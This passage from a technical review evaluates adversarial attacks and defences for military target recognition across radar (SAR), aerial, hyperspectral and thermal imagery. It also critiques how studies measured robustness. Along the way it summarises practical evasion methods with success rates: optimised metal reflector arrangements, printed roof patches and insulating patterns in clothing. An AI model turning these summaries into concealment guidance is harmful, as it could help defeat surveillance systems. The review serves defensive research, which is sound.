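The result still depends on a limit that a real attacker could ignore, because Peng and colleagues did not let a scatterer outshine the vehicle's brightest point. Radar software commonly scales an image by its brightest pixel, so a stronger reflector would make the whole vehicle look dimmer. In a smaller test on the ordinary networks, raising the limit by 1.5 decibels, or about 40% in power, increased the average success rate of a single scatterer from 46% to 79%. The defended networks were not tested with the higher limit. The peak echo of a corner reflector grows with the fourth power of its edge length, so making the edges 9% longer would be enough to produce that increase in power.

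### Self-supervised training

Researchers report much higher scores for other defences, usually achieved by changing how the network learns to represent an image before it learns the labels. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2021) wanted to avoid adversarial training's need for labels and its loss of accuracy on clean images.

1. Take an unlabelled radar image and make a second version of it by cropping, flipping or blurring.
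2. Use gradients to find the small change to the original image that moves its features, a list of 256 numbers, as far as possible from those of the second version.
3. Update the weights to bring the two sets of features back together.
4. After 200 passes through the data, train the network on clean images with labels.

The table gives the results on MSTAR for ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized network. The single-step method is the form of adversarial training that needs less computation, used here with a random start.

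| Training | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 86.2% | 79.1% | 70.0% |
| Adversarial, single step | 86.0% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
| Self-supervised | 95.1% | 80.9% | 60.7% |
| Self-supervised, then single step | 97.0% | 95.4% | 92.2% |

In tests by Xu and colleagues, self-supervised training appeared to match the robustness of adversarial training while losing less than a quarter as much accuracy. But they generated every attacked image against the ordinary classifier and tested all the defences on those same images, so no defended network faced an attack designed for it. Testing this way can greatly overstate robustness, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

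Other results also suggest that the test was too easy. Doubling the budget lowered the single-step network's accuracy by only two points. On a second dataset, with 86 test images of ships, that method scored 59.3% without an attack and 60.5% under PGD, so the attack slightly improved its accuracy. The robust figures in the table are best read as measuring protection against an enemy who has only an undefended practice network and doesn't suspect a defence.

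The clean accuracy figures do not have this problem, but they vary so much that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy on MSTAR remains uncertain. PGD training lowered it by 11.4 points in Xu and colleagues' tests and by only 1.6 in Peng and colleagues', though Xu and colleagues used twice the budget and different networks. In a further test with only a tenth of the labels, Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training sharply reduced clean accuracy, while the self-supervised methods did better on both clean and attacked images. Those methods would suit armed forces, which are short of labelled images.

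### Training on both attacks at once

The obvious response to Peng and colleagues' results is to train on pixel changes and scatterers together. In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) did this with a larger network, ResNet-50. They cut 27,000 smaller pictures from the MSTAR training images and made two attacked versions of each, one with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and one with three scatterers on the vehicle. The network first learned to give similar features to pictures of the same class, clean or attacked, and different features to pictures of other classes, and then learned the labels.

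FACTUAL reached 99.7% accuracy on clean images, 89.6% under PGD and 94.4% on a mixture of PGD and scatterer images. If the mixture contained equal numbers of each, accuracy on the scatterer images must have been about 99%. That is more than twice what Peng and colleagues achieved against three scatterers. If the attacks were equally strong, FACTUAL would nearly solve the problem of scatterer attacks.

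At least one of the attacks used to test FACTUAL must have been much weaker than its counterpart in other studies. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 44.5% accuracy on the same kind of mixture. In tests by Peng and colleagues, three scatterers alone left a ResNet-50 with under 15%, and in tests by Xu and colleagues, PGD at the same budget left one with under 2%. Keeping scatterers on the vehicle and running the search for only ten iterations would each explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they optimised the test attacks against the finished network, and they tested no type of attack that was absent from training.

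Their comparison with earlier work also contains an error. They list ordinary adversarial training at 60.47% accuracy both with and without an attack, but Xu and colleagues reported that figure for ships. Their MSTAR figures were 86.2% without an attack and 79.1% with one. Using the MSTAR figures, FACTUAL's lead under PGD shrinks from 29 points to about 10, and the older result comes from a smaller network and a different test. FACTUAL may well be an improvement, but these figures cannot show how large it is.

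### Filtering the image first

A defender can also try to clean the image before classifying it. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) describes a network that rebuilds the radar image from a compressed description. The vehicle's strongest scatterers guide the rebuilding, because small pixel changes alter their arrangement less than they alter the image's general appearance. The network learns to separate the information that helps identify the vehicle and discards the rest. On MSTAR, the method scored over 90% under weak perturbations and over 60% under stronger ones.

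A filter needs testing against attacks designed with it in mind more than most defences do, because it may by chance remove changes that the attacker computed for the classifier alone. The paper's abstract does not state whether the attacks took the filter into account. The method's reliance on strong scatterers is an obvious weak point that also needs testing, because an enemy can add such scatterers with metal reflectors.

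### Changing the signal instead of the image

A third option, besides editing pixels or attaching metal, is to alter the radar signal before the software turns it into an image. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, tried adversarial training of this kind at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. They simulated 715 objects (cylinders, cones, cylinders with domes, and hourglasses) and generated 1,000 radar images of each from different positions. During training, a single gradient step changed the simulated echoes slightly, and the software then formed the image as usual.

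They measured robustness by the smallest change that fools the network, divided by the size of the image:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\|r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $D$ is the set of test images and $r(x)$ is the smallest successful change to image $x$ that a standard attack could find. The attack ran against each trained network itself, so this was a defence-aware test, though against only one kind of attack.

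Adversarial training raised $\rho$ from 0.0201 to 0.0213, so the attacker needed a change of 2.1% of the image's size instead of 2.0%. This small gain could be due to chance, because each value has a reported uncertainty of 0.0011. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. A second technique, which gives similar features to objects of the same class, size and orientation, raised accuracy to 92.1% when used alone. Combining the two gave 88.9% accuracy and the highest $\rho$, 0.0224, but that $\rho$ value has an uncertainty of 0.0026.

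The training perturbation was very small, which may explain the weak result. Goodwin and colleagues also recognised a more basic limitation, that the slight changes their method spreads over the whole signal may not correspond to anything an enemy could build. They proposed training instead on specific additions to an object, such as bolts, grooves and antennas. Four years later, Peng and colleagues took a similar approach with their scatterers.

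Some radars identify targets from a range profile instead of an image. A range profile is a one-dimensional signature that records how strong the echo is at each distance. A radar with bandwidth $B$ can separate points that are $c/2B$ apart. At the half-gigahertz bandwidth that Goodwin and colleagues simulated, this is 30 centimetres, so an object four metres long would fill about 13 steps of the profile. A radar image combines the echoes of many pulses sent from different positions along the flight path.

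A range profile describes the vehicle with far fewer values than an image does, so one added reflector changes a much larger share of it. The profile also does not record where the reflector lies across the line of sight, so the classifier cannot use that position to recognise the reflector as an addition. Both facts suggest that range profiles would be easier to attack. The defence experiments on MSTAR and the simulated shapes all used two-dimensional images, so their robustness figures should not be applied to range profiles.

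### Whether the network recognises the vehicle or the ground

Each MSTAR class comes from a single scene, so a network could learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SRAW-Attack* that this happens. Their heat maps of the image regions that most influence a classifier's answer showed more weight on the background than on the vehicle. If they are right, part of a network's apparent robustness comes from relying on surroundings that an attack on the vehicle does not change.

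Their attack exploits this by bending the image. It uses gradients to shift nine control points in a three-by-three grid, which stretches the picture smoothly. The eight outer points can move further than the centre point, which is on the vehicle and can move only a little. The attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on average against eight ordinary networks, compared with 73.0% for PGD.

PGD training offered less protection against bending than against pixel changes. For one network, it reduced the success rate of the PGD attack from 79.1% to 48.3%, but that of the bending attack only from 81.7% to 63.0%. This result, from a different laboratory and a different attack, is further evidence that networks overfit to the type of attack used in training. The bending attack is not a practical threat at present. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to carry out physically, but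 suggest that jamming with false echoes might one day make it possible.

The evidence suggests that networks rely on the background, but it is incomplete. Heat maps show where a network is sensitive, which is not always what it uses to decide. The attack also had more freedom to move the background, so its success does not show which region mattered more. A result from Peng and colleagues seems to point the other way: a single scatterer that started on the background fooled networks 21% of the time, compared with 46% for one that started on the vehicle or in its shadow. The two findings are compatible if networks use the general texture of the ground, which one bright point barely alters.

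Adversarial training might reduce the networks' reliance on the background. In Xu and colleagues' heat maps, defended networks responded mainly to the centre of the image, while the ordinary network responded to a wider area. A better test would be to cut out each vehicle and place it on the background from another class's images. This would take little work because a public set of outlines already marks the vehicle, shadow and background in MSTAR images. If accuracy fell sharply, both the clean and the robust scores on this dataset would overstate how well the networks recognise the vehicles themselves.

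### Reflectors that work from any direction

The scatterer attacks of Peng and of Ye and their colleagues choose new reflectors for every image, as if the attacker knew exactly where the radar would be. The crew of a real vehicle has to fix its reflectors in place before the aircraft arrives. Lemeire and colleagues therefore looked for one arrangement that works from all sides, by maximising the average loss over many views:

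$$\max_{\Theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_n+I_n(\Theta)),\,y\big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_n$ is the MSTAR image from direction $n$, $y$ is the correct label and $I_n(\Theta)$ is the simulated image of the reflectors from that direction. The arrangement $\Theta$ consists of 13 numbers that give the positions and angles of four reflectors. Each reflector has three square plates 30 centimetres wide and returns a strong echo over a quarter of a circle, so four can cover every direction.

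The best reflector arrangements fooled an undefended network in 69.1% of views. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. A single reflector had a success rate of 99.2% when the attacker knew the radar's direction exactly, but only 47.3% when he knew it to within 45 degrees. Uncertainty about the flight path therefore hinders the attacker considerably but does not make the attack impractical.

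Four reflectors in random positions fooled the classifier only 7.4% of the time, so scrap metal on a vehicle would do little harm to it. The attacker has to optimise the positions, but can sometimes do so on a different network from the one under attack. Arrangements optimised on one network fooled a second in 76.9% of views, more often than they fooled the first. Success against other networks was usually lower, so keeping the classifier secret helps in some cases but is not dependable.

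Lemeire and colleagues did not test a defended network. Scatterer training might work better against their attack than against Peng and colleagues' attack, because a fixed arrangement cannot be adjusted for each image. But an attacker with eight reflectors would exceed the three that Peng and colleagues used in training. An experiment combining the two methods would need no new data.

No defended radar classifier in these studies has been tested against real reflectors. Ye and colleagues simulated the reflectors, and Peng and colleagues left real-world tests to future work. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated any attack of this kind on a synthetic aperture radar. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and the possibility that the vehicle blocks a reflector from view. They also assume that the crew can place every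 reflector precisely, even where it might obstruct a hatch or a sight. Some reflectors may stand on the ground beside the vehicle, so the crew would have to set them up again each time it moved.

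## Tests on aerial and satellite detectors, from digital patches to printed ones

Several groups have printed adversarial patches, laid them on real vehicles and filmed them from a drone or a tall building, whereas radar researchers have so far only simulated their reflectors. The vehicles were civilian cars, and in most trials the detector had no defence.

Overhead pictures are hard for a detector even without an attack, because the objects are small. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) reports that the median labelled object in VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures, is only 34 pixels across. Labels are also scarce. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the radar work of the same name, points out that every site has its own camera angle, altitude and lighting, so someone has to label matching pictures by hand.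 A site typically has hundreds of these labelled pictures, while robustness can require more examples than ordinary accuracy does.

The attacker benefits from the fact that roofs face the camera. A flat sheet on a roof stays in view from almost every heading and travels with the vehicle. But small objects limit him too. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how much of a pattern survives the distance. If a patch has $R$ pattern elements along a side of $s$ metres, and each camera pixel covers $g$ metres of ground, then

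$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

elements fall within the width of one pixel. Their example is a two-metre decal with 256 elements per side and pixels that cover 5.6 centimetres. The camera blends about seven elements into each pixel width, and the whole decal spans about 36 pixels. Any finer texture is lost before the detector sees the image.

### Patches in the file and patches on the roof

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) makes the military interest in such patches explicit. The Dutch research organisation TNO carried out the study with the Dutch defence ministry and three universities. Camouflage nets are impractical for large objects such as aircraft, but if software sorts the drone footage and passes only its detections to an operator, a patch that defeats the software may be enough to hide them.

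Adhikari and colleagues digitally pasted adversarial patches onto aircraft, including jet fighters, in satellite and aerial images. They measured average precision (AP) against the detector's own output without patches, which counts as 100. A patch one fifth as wide and as high as the box around the aircraft cut AP to 5.6, while a patch of random noise of the same size cut it to 52.3. When the patches were half as wide, the adversarial patch cut AP to 37.8 and the noise patch to 94.0. A large adversarial patch beside the aircraft cut it only to 83.3. They did not print any of these patches, but they expected a printed one to have a similar effect.

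Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patches. They filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground around the car so that a driver could park between them. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, later re-optimised both designs. The table shows how far each design reduced the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object.

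| Test in the side street | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, Du and colleagues | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Digital, Woo and Lee | 72.6% | 85.5% |
| Printed, grey car parked in the sun | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Printed, white car parked in the sun | 71.5% | 25.2% |

The strips did better than the roof patch in digital tests but worse in physical ones. Woo and Lee argue that the strips need precise placement because they work by disturbing the car's surroundings, while a roof patch keeps its position on the car however the camera moves. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Woo and Lee's table of printed results repeats scores from Du and colleagues, whom they cite, so both papers rely on a single physical trial, and only two cars had both designs.

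The digital ranking also depends on the measure. In Woo and Lee's tests, the roof patch cut AP from 56.2 to 6.0 and the strips cut it to 7.5, so the roof patch was slightly more effective by that measure. A roof patch of random noise cut AP to 20.0. More than two thirds of the roof patch's effect therefore came from having an unfamiliar object on the roof, and the rest came from the optimised pattern.

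Shrestha and colleagues found much the same with four detectors. After subtracting the effect of a control patch of the same size, their attack succeeded on at most 2.6% of vehicles. They also attacked models that label every pixel of an image. A patch optimised for a single picture made one such model lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, but a patch that had to work on every vehicle removed only 6.5%. They detected no effect from printed decals, but the trial was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate their simulation predicted, since its results are compatible with a rate of up to 13.3%. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who concluded from an earlier printed trial that the threat to overhead detectors may be lower than previous work suggested.

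Printed roof patches can work, but not reliably. Even in the trial by Du and colleagues, the patches reduced objectness in drone footage by 79% for a blue car in the shade but only 25% for a white car in the sun.

### Adversarial training of a detector

A detector can misplace an object's box as well as mislabel the object. Each error has its own loss, and the gradients of the two losses often point in different directions. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) therefore made two altered copies of each training picture, one to raise the labelling loss and one to raise the location loss, and trained the detector on whichever copy gave the higher total loss. Each copy was made in a single attack step that changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

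They trained on about 16,000 ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 classes. The scores are AP averaged over the classes.

| Training | No attack | Attack on labels | Attack on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, one attack on both losses together | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial, stronger of two separate attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

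Separating the attacks clearly helped, but the detector still lost 24 points on unaltered pictures. On COCO, a larger collection with 80 classes, AP fell from 39.8 to 27.8. In both cases the detector lost about a third of its ordinary performance, much more than the roughly eight points that image classifiers lose on average. Adversarial training raised the COCO score under one published attack from 2.8 to 16.5, which is still poor.

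Zhang and Wang report that their detectors still made mistakes on small objects and on classes that look alike. Military vehicles seen from above are small and look alike. Zhang and Wang's attacks also changed every pixel slightly, so the scores are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle a patch on a roof.

Later work tried to recover the lost accuracy. One method uses separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values, for clean and attacked pictures, so that the same layers do not have to suit both. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) tested a version with three sets of these layers, for clean pictures, labelling attacks and location attacks. It did best on corrupted images but poorly on clean ones, probably because the attacked pictures dominated the training. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in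 Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) points out that earlier methods left out the objectness loss, and adds it to the training attack. This matters for roof patches because those of Du and colleagues attack the objectness score.

The detector RobustDet first judges whether a picture is adversarial and then adjusts its weights accordingly. It beats Zhang and Wang's method on both clean and attacked pictures, but the gap between its clean and attacked scores is still at least 20 points, according to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Its first step is also an obvious target for an attacker who knows about the defence and could try to make an attacked picture look clean.

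### Random patches instead of adversarial ones

Wang, Lau and colleagues wanted a robust car detector for a site with few labelled images. They used the 843 side-street images from Du and colleagues, the first 780 for training and the last 63 for testing. They started with YOLOv3, an older YOLO model already trained to detect cars on a large collection of overhead images.

They first tried adversarial training, fine-tuning the detector with Zhang and Wang's method and with another from 2020. The results were highly unstable and bad in every setting, and were left out of the tables. The most direct evidence on adversarial training for a small aerial dataset is therefore a failed attempt with no published figures. This failure may not be conclusive, because YOLO lacked the adversarially pre-trained backbone that *PBCAT* relies on, and Zhang and Wang had twenty times as many images.

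Wang, Lau and colleagues replaced the inner attack with something much simpler:

1. Fine-tune the detector on the site's pictures in the ordinary way, with ten copies of each picture under random weather effects.
2. Continue on pictures in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black, with a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car.
3. Finish on a mixture of the blacked-out pictures and the originals, again with random patches on the cars.

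The second phase is meant to stop the detector from relying on the surroundings. The third is necessary because a detector trained only on cars against black may learn to classify anything that isn't black as a car. The random patches train it to recognise a car that has something on its roof. None of these steps requires gradients with respect to the image, or any labels beyond the boxes already required to train the detector.

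Each attack used one roof patch for all cars. The transfer patch was made using the detector before it was trained on images of the site, and the defence-aware patch was made using the finished detector. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the real cars, from 0 to 1, and the AP, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Confidence: no patch | Confidence: transfer patch | Confidence: defence-aware patch | AP: no patch | AP: defence-aware patch |
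|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No site pictures | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 89 | 19 |
| Fine-tuning with weather effects | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 100 | 95 |
| The same, with random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 100 | 92 |
| Random patches, then black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 64 | 30 |
| All three phases | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 100 | 97 |

The full method lowers confidence only slightly on clean pictures and raises it a great deal under attack. Random patches alone raised confidence under the defence-aware attack only from 0.14 to 0.25. Most of the gain came with the black backgrounds, which also caused many false alarms, but the third phase removed these. The MSTAR experiments suggest that radar classifiers rely on the ground around a vehicle, so masking the background during training might be worth trying there too.

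Plain fine-tuning and the other defences in the comparison scored between 0.14 and 0.30 under the defence-aware patch. The other defences included smoothing over many noisy copies of the picture, JPEG compression, and software that finds and masks patches. For these three, Wang, Lau and colleagues reused the patch made against the underlying fine-tuned detector, so the attack did not account for the added defence. A patch that did could only have lowered the scores, so the comparison, if anything, favours these three defences.

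The method also worked in a second scene, a crowded car park shown in 541 pictures filmed from a moving drone. There, the detector's confidence under the defence-aware patch was 0.71 with the method and 0.43 with plain fine-tuning. For a much smaller YOLO model of the kind a drone might carry, confidence under a patch made on YOLOv3 was 0.68 with the method and 0.55 with plain fine-tuning.

### What the confidence scores hide

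Average confidence can be a misleading measure of safety, because a detector can miss many vehicles even when its mean score is well above the detection threshold. An operator sees only the boxes that score above this threshold, usually 0.5, so the number of cars below it matters more. Under the defence-aware patch, the scores averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If they were normally distributed, the detector would have missed about 27% of the cars.

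The defence made much less difference to AP, which under the defence-aware patch was 95 with plain fine-tuning and 97 with the full method. AP depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, and although the patched cars scored only 0.14 on average, they still ranked above nearly everything else in the scene. An operator who lowered the threshold far enough would have found almost all of them, with few false alarms and without any special training of the detector. Much of this robustness seems to come from the weather effects, because fine-tuning without them gave an AP of only 27 under the same kind of attack.

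Lowering the threshold would be an easy defence, but it may not work elsewhere. The detector was trained on the same street where it was tested. Open country contains many more things that look slightly like a vehicle, and a detector with a low threshold would mistake some of them for vehicles. The attack was also designed to lower confidence, and one designed to lower AP might have done more damage. Still, the full method's large advantage is partly due to a fixed threshold, which a defender could change.

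The test set is also small. Its 63 pictures come from the end of one sequence, taken by one camera above one street, so they provide much less independent evidence than 63 unrelated pictures would. The difference between 0.62 and 0.14 is too big to be chance in that street, and the car park results support it. These tests don't show whether it would hold for armoured vehicles in a wood.

Wang, Lau and colleagues also tried to break their own defence by changing one element of the attack at a time.

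| Change to the defence-aware attack | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| Different optimiser | 0.66 |
| Patch made on ordinary pictures only | 0.57 |
| Attack on the final probability instead of the raw score | 0.57 |
| Attack on the average score instead of the highest | 0.52 |
| Random starting pattern | 0.48 |

Starting from the transfer patch, which should have helped the main attack, made it weaker against this detector, apparently because the detector no longer had the weaknesses of the undefended one. The strongest variant pushed average confidence below the usual threshold, so 0.48 summarises the defence better than 0.62. An attacker could also combine several of these changes. The other defences were not tested in the same way, so their scores might fall further too.

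### Printed patches and toy cars

In the printed trial, Wang, Lau and colleagues used only the transfer patch. With the patch on the roof of a real car in the side street, the undefended detector had a confidence of 0.01, the fine-tuned detector 0.38, and the detector with all three phases 0.75. The last two figures are within 0.02 of the digital ones, so the digital test was a good guide to the printed one, at least for a large patch of the roof design seen from 40 metres.

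This is the best evidence so far that a robustness gain on overhead images can hold when the patches are printed. It covers an attacker who developed the patch against the undefended detector and did not know about the defence. Printing the strongest patch designed with knowledge of the defence would be a much harder test, and the materials for it already exist.

They also tested whether motion blur would stop the patch from working. Driving real cars fast in a small space was too dangerous, so they filmed three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors and ran the detectors trained on the side street on the footage. The patch still worked on the fine-tuned detector, whose confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.23. The defended detector's confidence was 0.59 with the patch, but only 0.65 without it.

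That is a substantial loss of performance on unaltered targets, and it did not occur in the original street, where clean confidence was 0.92. Wang, Lau and colleagues suspect that their training makes the detector depend more heavily on the appearance of the car itself, which blur changes. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the defended detector would miss almost 30% of the unpatched toy cars. It would miss fewer cars overall than the fine-tuned one only if more than about two in five carried patches. The calculation is crude, and toy cars are a poor stand-in for vehicles on a road. But an army rarely gets to choose the speed, season or light in which it meets the enemy, so a defence that loses accuracy in unfamiliar conditions could perform worse in combat than tests at the training site indicate.

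### Many bands, uneven protection

Some aircraft and satellites carry hyperspectral sensors, which record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands instead of three colours. Software can tell materials apart by their spectra, so these sensors are attractive for finding paint and netting among real vegetation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on classifiers that label ground cover types in four public scenes.

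They compared the standard method with a variant that other researchers designed for remote sensing. The variant first trains the network on clean images, then on clean and attacked images together. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Scene | Standard: clean | Standard: attacked | Variant: clean | Variant: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.1% | 75.3% | 86.8% | 28.8% |
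| Salinas | 87.2% | 86.4% | 99.6% | 62.9% |
| Houston | 92.5% | 34.2% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Washington | 88.1% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 40.0% |

Standard training was far more robust in all four scenes, and AutoAttack gave the same ranking in the three where there was enough memory to run it. The variant was better on clean images in three scenes, so the choice between them is largely the familiar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The Houston result also shows that averages across datasets can mislead, since the standard method kept 86% in one scene but 34% in another.

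Protection also varied within a scene. After standard adversarial training, many classes tended to be mistaken for a single dominant one. In the Pavia scene, much of the bare soil was misclassified as meadow. Zhang and colleagues trace the effect to the spectra. They used an angle to measure how much each class's average spectrum differs from the others, and under attack the angle for bare soil shrank from 71 to 54 degrees. Errors were spread more evenly on two collections of ordinary satellite pictures, so the problem may be specific to hyperspectral data.

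An enemy would most like to make a target recogniser mistake an unusual material for meadow. A model could have high average robust accuracy but almost no protection for a rare class such as painted metal, and developers would notice only if they reported each class separately. Giving more weight to rare classes and to classes with similar spectra helped in these tests, raising clean accuracy in the Washington scene to 98.0% and accuracy under PGD to 89.9%. However, all of the attacks edited the data file across the full set of bands, and someone painting a real object has much less control over its spectrum.

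### Patches that give the vehicle away

A defender may not need a robust vehicle detector if the patch is easy to find. Van Etten investigated this at IQT Labs, the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies. He first pasted ten patches published by other researchers onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.999.

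He then made 24 new patches, some partly transparent to make them harder to spot, and pasted them onto buses, cars, trucks and vans in VisDrone pictures. The patches reduced the vehicle detector's average F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of the 24 scored 0.68 across the whole set, so the patches were on average easier to find than the vehicles without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were easier to spot.

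Running a patch detector alongside the vehicle detector would therefore have made most of these patches reveal the vehicles they were meant to hide. But the patch detector has the same weakness as adversarial training, because it learns from the attacks its designers show it and can miss others. It almost entirely missed two black-and-white patches that were not among the ten used for training, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of the two was also the most effective of all 24 at hiding vehicles. Van Etten had not designed them to evade the patch detector, but an informed enemy would.

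Adhikari and colleagues had found that making a patch less colourful weakened it considerably, which suggested that an attacker had to choose between an inconspicuous patch and an effective one. But their patch covered about 1% of the box around an aircraft, while Van Etten's best black-and-white pattern covered a quarter of the vehicle. An attacker who can cover that much of the target may not need colour.

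## Tests on thermal infrared detectors

A thermal camera records the heat that objects radiate, not their colour, so an attacker who wants to fool a thermal detector has to change how warm parts of a vehicle or person appear. Several groups have done this with insulation, cold packs and metal foil. A few have trained detectors to resist such attacks, but they tested these defences only on image files, mostly of pedestrians.

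### Heat as a pattern

The radiation leaving a surface depends on its temperature and its emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter. Skin, cloth and most paints have high emissivity, and bare aluminium has low emissivity. A poor emitter is a good reflector, so the camera partly sees the heat of the surroundings in it. Summed over all wavelengths, an opaque surface at temperature $T$ in surroundings at temperature $T_s$ (both in kelvin) sends out

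$$M = \varepsilon\sigma T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_s^4,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity and $\sigma$ a physical constant. The attacker can lower $T$ with insulation or a cold pack, or lower $\varepsilon$ with foil. If the temperatures are not far apart, lowering the emissivity by $\Delta\varepsilon$ makes the surface look cooler by about $\Delta\varepsilon\,(T-T_s)$. A change of 0.32 on a surface 8 degrees warmer than its surroundings makes it look about 2.6 degrees cooler. If the two are equally warm, the pattern disappears.

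Thermal patterns are much cruder than printed ones. Heat spreads sideways and blurs the edges, the cameras have few pixels, and the image has one brightness channel instead of three colours. The material usually offers only two levels, such as cold and not cold. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called HotCold Block, whose patch has nine cells, each hot or cold. That allows 512 patterns, not counting the choice of where to place them.

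The patterns also change with the weather. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* that the same clothes looked different in thermal images taken by day and by night, indoors and outdoors. They hid 36 squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside a coat. An ordinary YOLOv9 detector missed the wearer in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% when the squares were in random positions. Above about 30°C, the squares became almost as warm as the wearer and the pattern faded.

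A defender should therefore train on footage from different seasons and times of day, adding large, smooth shapes with one or two brightness levels at many positions and contrasts. The faint pixel noise that PGD produces does not resemble anything an enemy could attach to a vehicle. Attackers have few patterns to choose from, so training might cover thermal attacks more easily than printed ones.

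### A digital overlay on military vehicles

Van Lier and colleagues computed a faint overlay for footage of Soviet military vehicles. Its pattern is too fine for heat to produce, so only an enemy with access to the image stream could use it. An overlay optimised on vehicles at 1,500 metres still cut AP by 89% on average at seven other distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The abstract reports a median cut of over 95% across both distances and vehicle types. The detailed results support this for vehicle types, where the median is 97%, but the median across distances is 90%.

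Overlays made for each kind of footage cut the average precision (AP) for the T-72 tank from 79 to 0 in daytime infrared, from 79 to 9 at night, and from 93 to 20 in visible light. The daytime infrared overlay reduced AP by only 39% on night footage, and the night overlay reduced it by only 42% on daytime infrared footage.

Van Lier and colleagues left robust detectors to future work, but they noticed a possible way to detect the attack. The overlay adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur, so it might show up in the image's frequency spectrum or make the compressed file larger. An attacker who expected these checks could try a smoother overlay, though that would probably weaken the attack.

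### Training against pixel changes

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of adversarial training for an infrared detector in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*. The M³FD dataset they used has 4,200 images with people, cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and lamps, and all the vehicles are civilian. They compared Zhang and Wang's detector training method, which uses the stronger of two attacks, with a new method that models thermal radiation.

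The new method relies on the order of objects by brightness, which is often more stable than brightness itself. For example, people might look brighter than cars in most images, even though the brightness of both changes with the weather.

1. Rank the classes in each training image by average brightness, using the correct boxes.
2. Rank them again using the boxes that the detector predicts, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two rankings, from −1 to 1.
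3. Multiply the image's loss by $1-\log(1+\rho/2)$. This weight is 0.59 if the rankings agree and 1.69 if they are reversed, so training concentrates on images where the predicted boxes contradict the physical order.
4. Give slightly more weight to images whose classes keep a stable order across the dataset. If people are brighter than cars in 90% of images and darker in 10%, the stability is 0.8. If the split is even, it is zero.

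The best version combined this with SALC, an existing robust training method. The table shows the AP of a YOLOv8 detector without an attack and under 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Zhang and Wang's method: clean | Zhang and Wang's method: attacked | Best version: clean | Best version: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M³FD | 81.6 | 11.8 | 65.8 | 55.9 | 73.9 | 69.9 |
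| FLIR (street scenes) | 68.7 | 7.9 | 45.1 | 38.2 | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| KAIST (pedestrians) | 74.9 | 7.2 | 51.5 | 41.7 | 67.2 | 56.6 |

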